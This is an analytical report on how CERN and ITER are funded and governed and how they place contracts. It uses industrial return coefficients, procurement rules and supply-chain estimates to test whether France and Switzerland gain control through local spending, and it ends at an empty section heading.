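# How much CERN and ITER spend in their host countries, and whether it gives the hosts control

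## Who pays for CERN and ITER, who votes and who places the contracts

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, just outside Geneva. Twenty-five countries pay for it, and its staff run the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in a ring-shaped tunnel that passes under both countries. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France, beside the Cadarache nuclear research centre. The European Union and six countries are building it to find out whether fusion, the process that heats the sun, can supply energy on Earth.

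Many countries fund CERN and ITER, and both projects spend a good deal of the money close to their sites. The host states, the countries where the projects are located, are France and Switzerland for CERN and France for ITER. One might suspect that local spending leads to host control, because contracts and jobs create a group of firms, officials and politicians in the host country who want control of the project and get it. Testing this requires knowing who pays, who votes and who signs the contracts, and the two projects differ on all three.

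### CERN: cash by national income, one vote each

CERN's members pay in cash. The founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), bases each Member State's share of the budget on its average net national income over the three latest years for which statistics exist. The Council, the members' governing body, may cap what any one country pays or adjust a share for special circumstances such as low income per head.

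CERN's Member States owe 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026. Germany owes 20.44% of this, the United Kingdom 15.07%, France 12.96%, Italy 9.64% and Spain 7.01%. Switzerland, which hosts CERN with France, owes 3.77%, or 46.5 million francs, and Estonia owes the least, at 0.17%. Associate Member States, which have looser ties to the laboratory, contribute about another 44 million francs.

Each Member State has one vote in the CERN Council regardless of how much it contributes, so Estonia's vote counts as much as Germany's. The two hosts, France and Switzerland, together supply 16.7% of the members' contributions and have two of the 25 votes (8%). Many of the more important decisions need the support of two-thirds of all Member States, currently 17. In theory, the 17 smallest contributors, which provide less than 23% of the money, could pass such a decision even if Germany, the United Kingdom,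 France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Poland all voted against it.

The CERN Council's rules of procedure allow members to require consensus on matters of major importance, which means that no country objects (CERN, 2023). Some proposals also need the support of the Finance Committee, where every Member State has a representative. If the committee withholds its support, the Council must send the proposal back before it can vote.

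Because the contributions are in cash, CERN does its own buying. The Director-General, its chief executive, answers to the Council, and neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. Under the Convention, member governments also agree not to try to influence them. A French or Swiss minister therefore has no formal way to request an order for a local firm, but governments can properly shape CERN's purchasing rules.

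### ITER: seven parties, and parts in place of money

ITER's seven parties are China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), through which the countries of the European Union act together in nuclear matters. They signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) in Paris in November 2006. The agreement designates Euratom the "Host Party" and France the "Host State". Only parties sit on the ITER Council, so France has no seat of its own, and the European Commission speaks there for Euratom.

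Europe pays five-elevenths of ITER's construction cost, a little over 45%, and the six other members pay one-eleventh each. Once the machine is running, Europe will pay 34%, the United States and Japan 13% each, and the remaining four members 10% each, according to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017).

ITER reports that about nine-tenths of the parties' contributions are in kind, meaning that they reach the site as finished components, systems or buildings instead of cash. Each party has set up a Domestic Agency to procure them, and Europe's is Fusion for Energy (F4E), in Barcelona. The agency signs a Procurement Arrangement with the ITER Organization, the international body at Cadarache that assembles the reactor and will operate it. The agency then finds a supplier, which usually delivers straight to the site. When the ITER Organization has checked that a milestone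 is complete, it credits the party with a value fixed beforehand. It counts these values in an in-house currency, the ITER Unit of Account, so that a party receives the same credit for a magnet whether a Japanese or a European factory makes it.

The credit does not depend on the work's actual cost. If a supplier's price doubles, the party pays the difference and gets no extra credit. Since 2015, however, a common reserve fund has covered additional costs caused by the ITER Organization's design changes. The parties also took on different kinds of work. The most conspicuous part of Europe's share is the buildings, which have to go up at the reactor site. A Korean agency can order a steel vessel in Korea, but F4E has to bring construction firms to Provence or find them there.

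France pays a large share of ITER's construction cost, although it has no seat of its own on the ITER Council. It covers 9.09% of the cost, a fifth of Europe's part, according to Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026). That is as much as China or the United States pays. Fusion for Energy's *Decision of the Governing Board Adopting Budget 2026* (2026) lists a French payment of 169.7 million euros, out of some 855 million for building ITER. France also pays into the EU budget, which supplies most of the rest.

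France does have a vote one level down, on F4E's Governing Board. The board's 2009 rules gave France five of the 70 votes, the same as Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Euratom (Fusion for Energy, 2009). The United Kingdom has since left. As Host State, France also has a representative in the small Bureau that prepares the board's decisions. Fusion for Energy's *Governance & Committees* does not list a place there for any other single country.

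### The return ratio and *juste retour*

The return ratio compares what a country pays with what its firms earn. It is the country's share of contract value divided by its share of contributions, so it works for large and small countries alike.

A country's return ratio is its share of the contracts divided by its share of the budget contributions. For example, a hypothetical laboratory has a budget of 1,000 million francs and spends 400 million of it on contracts. Its host pays 10% of the budget and the host's firms win contracts worth 120 million, or 30% of the total, so the host's ratio is 3. Another member pays 20% and its firms win 40 million, or 10% of the contracts, so its ratio is 0.5. A country that pays 100 million and has a ratio of 1 gets only 40 million back in orders, because the laboratory spends the rest of its budget on salaries and other costs.

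The ratio can be very high or low for countries that contribute little. If a country that pays 0.2% of this budget wins a single order for 4 million, its ratio is 5, higher than the host's, even though it won only a thirtieth as much business. If only contributing countries win contracts, the average ratio, weighted by what each country pays, must be exactly 1, so one country can be above 1 only if another is below it. As a hypothetical example, if French and Swiss firms supplied half of everything CERN bought, the hosts' joint ratio would be 3.0 on the 2026 contributions, and the other 23 members would average 0.6.

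Those other members would instead like *juste retour*, French for "fair return", the principle that each paying country's firms should receive contracts in proportion to its contribution, so that every ratio is close to 1. It appeals to finance ministries because money that comes back as orders is easier to defend in parliament. The objection is that it raises costs, since a buyer who must spread orders by nationality will sometimes have to pass over the best offer. CERN applies the principle loosely. It calculates an official ratio, the industrial return coefficient, and its *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* calls a country "poorly balanced" when the coefficient for supply contracts falls below 1.00.

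Under ITER's in-kind system, a party that delivers parts instead of cash can order them from its own industry, so the question of fair return between, say, India and Japan hardly arises. It does arise within Europe, because firms from many countries compete for F4E's common budget. France's return ratio is also hard to calculate. Its direct payment is a fifth of Europe's contribution, but it also helps fund the EU money that covers the other four-fifths. If it supplied a sixth of that money, its real share would be about a third, and a return ratio based on the direct payment alone would be about two-thirds too high.

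### The claim, and what "control" could mean

The claim that spending gives the host control has four steps: contracts and jobs go to the host country, the people who gain from them organise, their government acts on their behalf, and that government gains control of the project. The second and third steps assume a host constituency of firms, workers, local authorities and politicians who benefit from the project's presence and press their government to protect it.

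A host's "control" could mean at least five separate things, each with its own formal rule. For example, a host might be able to keep the project in its territory but have no say over who runs it.

| Meaning of control | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the site | Moving the seat from Geneva takes two-thirds of all Member States, and it can move only to the place of another CERN laboratory | The treaty names the French site; every party would have to ratify a change |
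| Setting the budget | Two-thirds of the Member States voting | Unanimity for the total; consensus or, failing that, a weighted vote for each year |
| Writing the purchasing rules | Two-thirds of all Member States | Unanimity for the ITER Organization's rules; F4E's board adopts its own financial regulation |
| Filling top posts | Two-thirds of all Member States appoint the Director-General | Unanimity for the Director-General; consensus or a weighted vote for other senior staff |
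| Blocking decisions | Nine states can stop anything that needs two-thirds of all; one can stop a new member or a treaty change | Any party can stop a unanimous decision; Euratom must also agree to decisions on safety and licensing |

Under these rules alone, no host controls either project. France and Switzerland together would need 15 other member states to pass a major decision in CERN's Council and seven to block one. At ITER, votes are weighted by contribution, which favours Europe, but France can use that weight only by persuading the European Commission. Hosting also removes the right to withdraw, which the ITER Agreement gives every other party after ten years.

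Formal rules do not determine all influence. Until 2015 the ITER Organization had seven deputy directors-general, one for each party, so nationality evidently counted for something in those appointments. The Commission described the cut to two as a step towards taking politics out of the organisation. The ITER Organization must also observe French rules on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, so French authorities can hold up the work without casting a vote in any council. They have this power because the site is in France, and would have it even if every contract went abroad. Their use of it would therefore not show whether local business drives French policy.

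### What would count as evidence

The claim that contracts go to the host is the easiest part of the chain to check. High return ratios over many years would support it, and ratios near 1 would refute it. If host firms do well only in cleaning, maintenance and construction, their proximity is enough to explain it without favouritism. Jobs have to be counted separately, because a firm with a French address can bring in workers or parts from elsewhere.

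A host constituency would include business associations, unions or local councils that campaign for the project and have something to lose. There are some signs of this at ITER. In its account of the French site, ITER describes an Industrial Committee that tries to increase the region's economic gains. It also credits the Cadarache centre, which belongs to the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, with rallying local politicians behind the French bid. But the centre is a state research body, and it rallied them before there were any construction contracts to defend. The state may therefore have organised local support rather than responded to it.

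Governments also want large laboratories for prestige, science and energy policy, so the French or Swiss government wanting the same thing as local firms doesn't show that the firms influenced it. Stronger evidence would be a government that changed its position after local pressure, or gave up something else it valued to protect local orders. A government that accepted rules that took business away from its own firms would be evidence against such influence.

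Showing that a host's pressure amounts to control requires a case in which the host got an outcome that other members opposed. It also requires a comparison with members that aren't hosts. Germany and the United Kingdom pay CERN more than France does but don't host it, so if they get their way just as often, size explains the result better than hosting. Switzerland is a better test because it pays only slightly more than Poland (3.8% against 3.3%), which makes any extra influence harder to attribute to money. It also matters what the host gave in return. A country that secures a site by outbidding its rivals has bought it on terms the others accepted, and may have given up posts or contracts to get it.

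## CERN's official figures on industrial return

CERN recalculates its industrial return coefficients every year and uses them to decide which countries' firms to favour in its tenders over the following twelve months. Each country has one coefficient for supply contracts and another for on-site service contracts. Switzerland has by far the highest value on both. France also does well, but several non-host countries do better in supply contracts.

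### How CERN calculates the coefficient

CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* gives the current definition of the return coefficients, which compare purchases with contributions over the last four calendar years. The coefficients in force from March 2026 to February 2027 therefore cover 2022 to 2025.

The four-year window evens out the effect of single contracts on small contributors' coefficients. Estonia pays about 2 million francs a year. Its one-year coefficient rose from 0.44 in 2021 to 2.16 in 2023, and the 2023 figure reflected only 564,000 francs of business, according to *ILO perspective* (2025), a presentation on the work of the Estonian and Latvian industrial liaison officers. Each member appoints such an officer to put its firms in touch with CERN.

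In *Report on Procurement for 2023* (2024), CERN's head of procurement, Cristina Lara, explained that CERN counts payments rather than orders. An order that CERN places in one year and pays for in the next counts towards the later year, so the timing of invoices can change a country's score. In *Group meeting Sept 2023*, Lara listed countries whose outstanding orders procurement staff should make sure CERN paid for before the end of the year, including Sweden, with more than 2 million francs, and Belgium, with about 650,000.

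CERN assigns goods to the country where they were made or last underwent a major transformation. A pump made in Germany counts as German even if a Geneva dealer sells it to CERN. Off-site services are assigned to the country where the work takes place. On-site services are assigned to the country where the firm is based, according to Lara's *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules* (2024); under the off-site rule, they would all count as French or Swiss. For example, a French cleaning company counts as French wherever its cleaners come from.

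The "supply" category that Lara used in *Group meeting (December 2023)* includes construction work, services performed off-site and services that need only an occasional visit to the site. A contract to build an office is therefore a supply contract, whereas a multi-year contract to clean that office is an on-site service.

Both coefficients exclude utilities, the largest of which is electricity. A review of eight high-value contracts, which Lara summarised at the same meeting, put CERN's commitments to the French power company EDF at 190.1 million francs, or 42% of the total. CERN now also treats insurance as a utility, according to its *Group meeting (March 2024)*. Its property insurance, worth 42.1 million francs in the same review, is with the Swiss insurer Mobilière. Both exclusions therefore leave out money that goes to firms in the host states.

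CERN also leaves out purchases made with external funds, money from sources other than the members' contributions. For example, research teams from other institutes often pay for detector parts that CERN orders for them. CERN also excludes goods from non-member countries, such as the United States and China. For supplies, it ignores single orders below 2,000 francs. The limit was 1,000 francs until 2024, but the change makes little difference. Lara counted 3,340 orders between the two limits in 2023, worth 4.8 million francs, or less than 2% of that year's supplies.

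To count as "well balanced", a country needs a coefficient of only 0.4 for on-site services, compared with 1.0 for supply contracts. By setting the lower target, CERN in effect accepts that most on-site service work will go to nearby firms. CERN (2017) also defined an overall coefficient that adds utilities back in, but a country's treatment in tenders depends on the separate coefficients for supplies and services.

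### The values for each country

Anders Unnervik of CERN gave the coefficients for 2019 to 2022 in *Report on Procurement during the period 1 January to 31 December 2022* (2023). For supply contracts, Switzerland had a coefficient of 5.06, France 1.25, Germany 0.91 and the United Kingdom 0.41. For on-site services, Switzerland had 9.89, France 2.52, Germany 0.12 and the United Kingdom 0.44.

France's figure for supplies was unremarkable, unlike Switzerland's. Hungary had 1.41, and Italy and Austria had 1.31 each. Hosting alone therefore does not seem to give a country a large advantage in everything CERN buys. Even in on-site services, France's 2.52 was lower than Denmark's 2.96.

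CERN's *Guidelines for Limited Tendering* gives more recent supply coefficients, for 2020 to 2023, for the countries with the lowest returns. The United Kingdom had risen to 0.50, while Romania had fallen from 0.74 to 0.35 after only one year of the four-year window changed. By the end of 2025, only Norway and Israel were below 0.4, a level that CERN's staff call "very poorly balanced". CERN had aimed to have no more than three such countries by then.

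The hosts also had an advantage in earlier years. CERN calculated supply coefficients of 4.50 for Switzerland and 1.88 for France for 2010 to 2013, and 3.73 and 1.57 for 2014. Germany's coefficients for the same periods were 0.62 and 0.59, and the United Kingdom's were 0.35 and 0.44. CERN's *2017 procurement report* (2018) lists both hosts as well balanced in both categories, based on figures for 2014 to 2017.

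The 2014 figures are not quite comparable with the later ones, since CERN's target that year was 0.91 instead of 1.0, apparently because goods from non-member countries still counted in the total. Dividing the 2014 figures by 0.91 gives about 4.1 for Switzerland, 1.7 for France and 0.65 for Germany. Compared with these adjusted figures, Switzerland's advantage was larger in 2019 to 2022, France's was smaller, and Germany was much closer to balance. However, 2014 is a single year and so a weak basis for a trend. Major building work for an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN counts as supplies, may also have raised the later Swiss figure.

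### From coefficients to shares of spending

Switzerland's coefficient of 9.89 is large partly because the country pays a small part of the budget. A country's share of the spending that CERN counts is its coefficient multiplied by its share of contributions. For Swiss supplies, this is 5.06 × 3.77%, or about 19%.

The table uses the 2024 contribution shares that CERN set for France, Germany and Denmark, and the 2026 shares for the other countries. The averages for 2019 to 2022 would be the right figures to use, but the shares change slowly. Germany's, for example, was 21.1% in 2024 and is 20.4% in 2026.

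| Country | Share of contributions | Supply coefficient | Share of supplies | On-site service coefficient | Share of on-site services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3.8% | 5.06 | 19.1% | 9.89 | 37.3% |
| France | 13.4% | 1.25 | 16.8% | 2.52 | 33.9% |
| Germany | 21.1% | 0.91 | 19.2% | 0.12 | 2.5% |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 0.41 | 6.2% | 0.44 | 6.6% |
| Italy | 9.6% | 1.31 | 12.6% | 0.21 | 2.0% |
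| Spain | 7.0% | 0.71 | 5.0% | 1.33 | 9.3% |
| Denmark | 1.9% | 0.36 | 0.7% | 2.96 | 5.5% |

The seven shares of on-site services add up to about 97%, which is plausible because the remaining countries had little or no such business. This suggests that the substitute contributions are roughly correct.

Swiss and German firms provided almost the same share of supplies, although Germany contributes more than five times as much to the budget. The two hosts, France and Switzerland, received about 36% of spending on supplies and 71% of spending on on-site services, but made roughly 17% of the contributions. The other members' return coefficients therefore averaged about 0.77 for supplies and 0.35 for services. Both averages are below CERN's targets and will remain so as long as the hosts keep shares of this size.

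CERN spent 269 million francs on supplies and 134 million on on-site services in 2023, according to Hartley's *Considerations on Holistic View of Return*. If the 2019 to 2022 shares still applied, Swiss firms received around 100 million francs that year, French firms 90 million and German firms 55 million. These sums may be slightly too high, because the total for supplies could include goods from non-member countries, which accounted for 11% of it in 2014.

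Swiss firms therefore receive about twice the 46.5 million francs that Switzerland contributes. France contributed 164 million francs in 2024 and Germany 258 million. In these two categories, French firms receive a little over half of their country's contribution and German firms about a fifth. France still counts as well balanced because the coefficient compares shares, not amounts.

### What the coefficient leaves out

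Discussions of industrial return usually focus on the supply coefficient. Christopher Hartley, who heads the CERN department responsible for procurement, pointed out that it covered only 22% of CERN's budget in 2023, even including construction.

The supply coefficient also covers less than half of what CERN buys. CERN's purchases in 2023 totalled 573 million francs. Besides the supplies and on-site services, CERN spent 78 million on utilities, and external funds paid for the remaining purchases, about 92 million.

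Hartley described construction, on-site services and utilities as very heavily dominated by local suppliers. Of these, the supply coefficient includes only construction, so it understates how much money stays near the site. The omission matters most for France because of the electricity. If French suppliers had received all 78 million francs of utility spending in 2023, the most they could have received, French firms' total would have been close to 170 million francs, about as much as France contributes.

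The evidence on construction is more mixed. When CERN held a forum for building firms in 2023, 34 of the 48 companies attending in person were French or Swiss. But in 2014 Italy had the largest share of CERN's spending on civil engineering and buildings, at 17.1 million francs out of 53.8 million. Spain had 12.1 million, France 10.9 million and Switzerland 8.5 million. Proximity is an advantage in construction, but distant firms can evidently win large building contracts at CERN in some years.

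Purchases reached 633 million francs in 2025, which CERN divides as follows.

| Category | Million francs | Share of the total | In a coefficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies | 295.8 | 46.7% | Yes, with exclusions |
| On-site services | 139.0 | 22.0% | Yes, with exclusions |
| Utilities | 102.7 | 16.2% | No |
| LHC experiments | 50.6 | 8.0% | No |
| Other external funds | 44.9 | 7.1% | No |

Almost a third of the spending, 198 million francs, therefore falls outside both coefficients. Spending on utilities was about 25 million francs higher than in 2023, although some of the increase may come from the decision to count insurance as a utility. Electricity could account for more of the spending in future because ARENH, a French scheme for nuclear electricity that let CERN buy some of its power at a low regulated price, has ended.

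The institutes that pay for the experiments' purchases may want the work done in their own countries, which makes these purchases hard to compare with CERN's other purchases. The Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO, 2025) included them in its count of all CERN orders since 1999, so its country shares do not match CERN's.

### Well balanced and poorly balanced countries in 2026–27

CERN classes Switzerland and France as well balanced in both categories from March 2026 to February 2027, in the lists it publishes for bidders. For supply contracts, only five other full members are well balanced: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Italy and Spain. The other 18, including Germany and the United Kingdom, are poorly balanced.

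Bulgaria's supply coefficient for 2019 to 2022 was only 0.25. But Bulgaria pays less than 0.4% of CERN's budget, so orders worth about 4 million francs over four years are enough to bring the coefficient to 1.0.

For on-site services, CERN lists Denmark, Slovakia, Spain and the host states as well balanced, and Germany as poorly balanced. It lists the United Kingdom under both headings, which must be a mistake. The British coefficient for 2019 to 2022 was 0.44, only just above the target.

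Some Associate Member States count as well balanced, whatever their coefficient, because they have reached a spending ceiling. CERN may not spend more on an associate's staff and firms together than the country contributes, which can leave very little room for contracts. In 2024 Latvia contributed 1,066,000 francs, and CERN spent 964,000 on Latvian personnel and 75,000 on purchases from Latvian firms, according to Hartley's *3rd Joint CERN-Latvia Liaison Update on Procurement Matters* (2024). Latvian firms could win only about 26,000 francs' worth of further business that year. Lithuania, Pakistan and Ukraine have reached their ceilings for 2026, so their place among the well-balanced countries for supplies does not indicate commercial success.

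### How CERN steers contracts towards other members

CERN can favour poorly balanced countries both before and after it receives bids. Under its *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025), the number of firms it invites from each country depends partly on the country's contribution and coefficient. It can also restrict a tender to countries with low returns, which it calls limited tendering. Once the bids are in, it can split the contract between several firms or use alignment, which lets a firm from a poorly balanced country match the lowest price.

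Alignment applies to contracts above 100,000 francs that CERN awards on price. Suppose that CERN wants to buy a set of steel vessels and receives four acceptable bids, each offering goods from the bidder's own country:

| Bidder's country | Status for supplies | Bid (francs) | Above the lowest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Well balanced | 1,000,000 | – |
| Netherlands | Poorly balanced | 1,120,000 | 12% |
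| United Kingdom | Poorly balanced | 1,180,000 | 18% |
| Poland | Poorly balanced | 1,300,000 | 30% |

The Swiss firm has made the lowest bid, but CERN first negotiates with the two lowest bidders from poorly balanced countries whose bids are within 20% of it. If the Dutch firm agrees to supply the vessels for 1,000,000 francs, it gets the contract. If it refuses and the British firm agrees, the British firm gets it. The Swiss firm wins only if both refuse. The Polish bid is too high for CERN to consider. If the Dutch firm had originally made the lowest bid, CERN would have accepted it.

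A bid's status depends on where the goods come from, not where the bidder is based. If the Swiss firm had offered vessels with at least 60% of their value originating in Germany, CERN would have treated its bid as coming from a poorly balanced country. A local firm can therefore avoid the disadvantage by importing from such a country, but the goods then count towards that country's coefficient.

Under alignment, CERN pays no more than the lowest bid, which answers the usual objection that fair-return rules raise prices. Prices may still rise over time, because a Swiss or French firm that can make the best offer and still lose has less reason to bid. Without its bid, the lowest price for others to match would be higher.

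If the order can be divided, CERN may instead split it, asking the Dutch and British firms to come as close as they can to 1,000,000 francs for the whole order. If they come down to, say, 1,010,000 and 1,030,000 francs and CERN finds this acceptable, it can divide the vessels between them and exclude the Swiss firm. The Dutch firm's part must be at least as large as the British firm's, because its original bid was lower. If only the Dutch firm comes down far enough and CERN still wants two suppliers, it turns to the remaining bidders, starting with the Swiss firm. The Swiss firm's part must then be at least as large as the Dutch firm's. Pierlot (2022) presented similar cases to Belgian companies in *Doing Business with CERN*.

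Limited tendering lets CERN restrict a tender to goods and services from countries with low coefficients, so the Swiss firm could not have offered Swiss vessels under it. Since July 2024 the eligible countries have been the 12 with the lowest coefficients. Previously only countries below 0.4 were eligible, so a country that rose just above that level lost its eligibility and could fall back below it. The 12 countries for 2026–27 include the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden and Belgium. Germany is not among them, so German firms can benefit from alignment and splitting but not from limited tendering.

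Limited tendering can cost CERN more because it excludes firms that might have charged less. Where possible, CERN runs an open tender for part of the same order alongside the limited one and compares the prices. It accepts a limited-tender price up to 20% above the best open offer for contracts up to 500,000 francs, 15% for those between 500,000 and 1 million, and 10% for larger ones.

CERN has seldom used this power. According to Lara's *Revision of Procurement Rules*, it ran one limited tender in 2018, none in 2020, and 17 out of 228 procedures in 2022. In 2023, it ran 11 out of 259. CERN expects limited tenders to make up no more than a quarter of procedures in future, and less than 15% of their value.

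These measures have little effect on on-site services, where the hosts' share is largest. CERN awards most of these contracts on "best value for money", which scores quality as well as price. Lara noted that alignment is impossible under this method. CERN does not expect to use limited tendering for these services either. In 2025 it also awarded building contracts on best value for the first time.

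## All CERN orders from 1999 to 2024, and why host firms win so many

Between 1999 and 2024, French and Swiss firms won more than half of CERN's orders by value, while France and Switzerland paid about 18% of the contributions. These figures come from *The Global Value Chains of CERN Procurement* (Streicher and Gabelberger, 2025), a study CERN commissioned from the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO). The study includes the utilities and externally funded purchases that CERN leaves out of its official coefficients, and estimates how much of the money went on to suppliers in other countries.

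### What the order data contain

Each year in this period, CERN placed between 40,000 and 90,000 orders, worth 350 million to more than 900 million francs in total. Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues (2026) used the same data for a broader study, *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities*. They counted over 1.3 million orders worth 14 billion francs, from more than 30,000 suppliers in 92 countries. The total includes in-kind contributions to projects that CERN manages, but not those to the experiments.

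Streicher and Gabelberger assigned each order to the supplier's country, whereas CERN's official figures use the country of origin. They also sorted the orders by product. CERN used about 620 product codes until 2015 and has used more than 2,400 since 2018, so they had ChatGPT match each code to a standard European product class and then checked the matches by hand. The classes are so broad that bicycles and spacecraft fall into the same one, and "Computers, electronics and optics" covers both office laptops and custom-built detector parts.

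### How the model traces the money

A firm that wins a contract keeps only part of the money. Suppose a Swiss firm sells CERN a cooling unit for 100,000 francs and spends 60,000 of that on parts from Germany. The remaining 40,000 francs is its gross value added, the value of its output minus the goods and services it buys to produce it. This covers its wages, the wear on its equipment and its profit. The German firm also keeps part of its 60,000 francs and spends the rest on steel and electronics, perhaps from Poland or China.

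Nobody has records of all these purchases, so Streicher and Gabelberger estimated them with an input-output model. Such a model uses tables of how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry. They entered CERN's orders by product and supplier's country and calculated three kinds of effect:

- Direct effects are the value added of CERN's own contractors.
- Indirect effects are the value added of the contractors' suppliers, those firms' suppliers, and so on down the chain.
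- Induced effects come from the further spending that this income pays for. Streicher and Gabelberger counted the replacement of worn-out equipment. Such studies can also count what employees spend on consumption.

In an average year, CERN's orders of 573 million francs led to 681 million francs of value added: 217 million direct, 320 million indirect and 144 million induced. The direct and indirect value added together come close to the value of the orders, because each firm either keeps its income as value added or passes it to a supplier.

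In the model, a CERN contractor buys its inputs like the average firm in its industry and country, which may be wrong for a maker of unusual detector parts. The 681 million francs are also not a net gain, since many of the people who worked on CERN's orders would otherwise have had other work. The estimate covers only CERN's purchases, so it excludes what its staff spend around Geneva.

### Return ratios with and without supply chains

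The table gives average shares for 1999 to 2024. Its last column is calculated like the return ratio, but with the share of value added instead of the share of contracts.

| Country | Contributions | Contracts | Value added | Return ratio | Ratio for value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3.6% | 25.3% | 16.5% | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| France | 14.7% | 28.9% | 22.5% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Germany | 20.5% | 7.0% | 9.3% | 0.34 | 0.45 |
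| United Kingdom | 15.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Italy | 11.1% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Counting supply chains lowers Switzerland's ratio by about a third and France's by about a fifth, but both remain far above those of the other large contributors. Switzerland paid in about 39 million francs a year, and CERN's orders generated about 112 million francs of value added there. Germany paid in 223 million, and the orders generated about 63 million of value added there.

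The hosts' combined share falls from 54.2% of contracts to 39.0% of value added, and the 15-point difference goes to countries that are not full members of CERN. The United States, for example, has 3.1% of the contracts and 6.0% of the value added, and China has 0.2% and 2.7%. The 21 other Member States in the model gain nothing as a group, with 37.8% of the contracts and 37.7% of the value added, because small losses elsewhere cancel out Germany's gain. (The model has no separate data for Israel and Serbia.)

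In Streicher and Gabelberger's figures, Switzerland's return ratio is about twenty times Germany's. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that contract volumes "roughly follow" contributions.

Their report also has a breakdown by product, which gives the hosts higher contract shares, 31% for France and 27% for Switzerland. They do not explain the difference, but they may have used two different totals. Their average of 573 million francs a year is 30 million higher than the 543 million that Rosemberg and colleagues give for the same orders. If the higher percentages refer to the lower total, French firms won about 170 million francs a year and Swiss firms 144 million. If the lower percentages refer to the higher total, they won 166 million and 145 million. These sums are nearly the same, which suggests that the extra 30 million francs went to firms in other countries. The return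 ratios are also similar with either set of percentages, at 2.0 or 2.1 for France and 7.0 or 7.4 for Switzerland.

The hosts' advantage is also more than thirty years old. According to a 1992 *Physics World* article cited in *Public procurement in Big Science* (Bastianin and Del Bo, 2020), France paid 17% of the contributions and received 33% of the orders, while Switzerland paid 4% and received 24%. These shares give return ratios of 1.9 and 6.0, close to the 1999–2024 averages, although CERN has built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) and admitted new members since 1992.

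### What French and Swiss firms sell to CERN

The product breakdown uses the higher contract shares, so France's points add up to 31.3 and Switzerland's to 26.6, apart from rounding.

| Product | Share of all orders | French firms (points) | Swiss firms (points) | Hosts' share of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, electronics and optics | 14.3% | 2.1 | 5.5 | 53% |
| Electrical equipment | 11.8% | 2.6 | 0.7 | 28% |
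| Specialised construction | 11.5% | 5.4 | 1.2 | 57% |
| Machinery | 9.1% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Electricity and gas | 8.7% | 7.7 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Construction of buildings | 5.6% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 34% |
| Metal products | 4.3% | 1.9 | 0.8 | 63% |
| Repair and installation | 3.7% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 81% |
| Civil engineering | 1.6% | 0.1 | 1.5 | about 100% |
| Security services | 1.5% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 93% |
| Everything else | 28.1% | 6.4 | 10.7 | 61% |

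Electricity accounts for a quarter of France's share of CERN orders. The electricity orders reflect the site's location and France's regulated price for nuclear power more than French firms' ability to beat foreign rivals. Excluding electricity, French firms have about 26% of orders and Swiss firms 28%.

French and Swiss firms won only 54% of all construction work, according to Streicher and Gabelberger's figures. Their statement that CERN rarely buys construction from outside the host states therefore overstates the hosts' share. Host firms won nearly all the civil engineering and more than half of the specialised work, which includes trades such as electrical installation. But Spanish firms won more of the work on buildings than the firms of either host.

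The hosts also do well in goods that suppliers can ship from anywhere. The six largest classes of manufactured goods make up 45% of CERN's orders, and French and Swiss firms each won about 22% of them. On these goods alone, France's return ratio would be 1.5 and Switzerland's 6.1. The need for power, guards and repair crews close to the site therefore cannot explain the whole advantage.

Swiss firms are especially strong in computers, electronics and optics, where they won 38% of the orders and German firms 9%. But Swiss firms won only 6% of the orders for electrical equipment, less than French, German, Italian or American firms. Electrical equipment reached 30% of CERN's orders between 2003 and 2005, during the construction of the LHC. If CERN simply preferred Swiss firms, they would probably have won a larger share of that category.

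More than a quarter of the Swiss total, 7.2 points, comes from products too small to have their own class in the breakdown. These may include insurance and temporary staff. Swiss firms won half of the orders for these products, so a large part of their success remains unexplained.

### Local dealers in foreign goods

Some of Switzerland's lead in electronics may come from Swiss dealers who sell foreign-made goods to CERN. The WIFO data count these sales as Swiss, but CERN's supply coefficient does not. If dealers explain part of the lead, Switzerland's share should be larger in the WIFO data than in CERN's, and the share of a manufacturing country such as Germany should be smaller.

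The table compares the two methods for goods and construction, which make up most of what CERN counts as supplies. The shares by supplier exclude firms from the United States, Japan and non-member countries. The shares by origin, derived from CERN's supply coefficients, are approximate.

| Country | By supplier, 1999–2024 | By origin, 2010–2013 | By origin, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 23% | 16% | 19% |
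| France | 28% | 28% | 17% |
| Germany | 10% | 13% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Switzerland's share is higher by supplier than by origin in both periods, and Germany's is lower. If dealers caused the entire Swiss difference, they would account for a sixth to a third of Swiss firms' orders for goods and construction. This test is rough because the columns cover different years and only the shares by supplier include externally funded purchases.

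Even so, dealers cannot explain most of the Swiss advantage. Switzerland's supply coefficient for 2019 to 2022 was 5.06 even though CERN assigned goods by country of origin. But the coefficient combines all supplies, so dealers could still account for much of the Swiss lead in computers and electronics. For example, Swiss firms could have sold CERN some of its more than 10,000 servers without building them.

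Dealers would also distort the estimates of value added. If a Geneva dealer sells CERN a server from Taiwan, the model counts it as a product of the Swiss electronics industry. Value added in Taiwan is then attributed to Switzerland, so the Swiss ratio of 4.6 after accounting for supply chains is probably too high.

### The chances of firms that registered for LHC work

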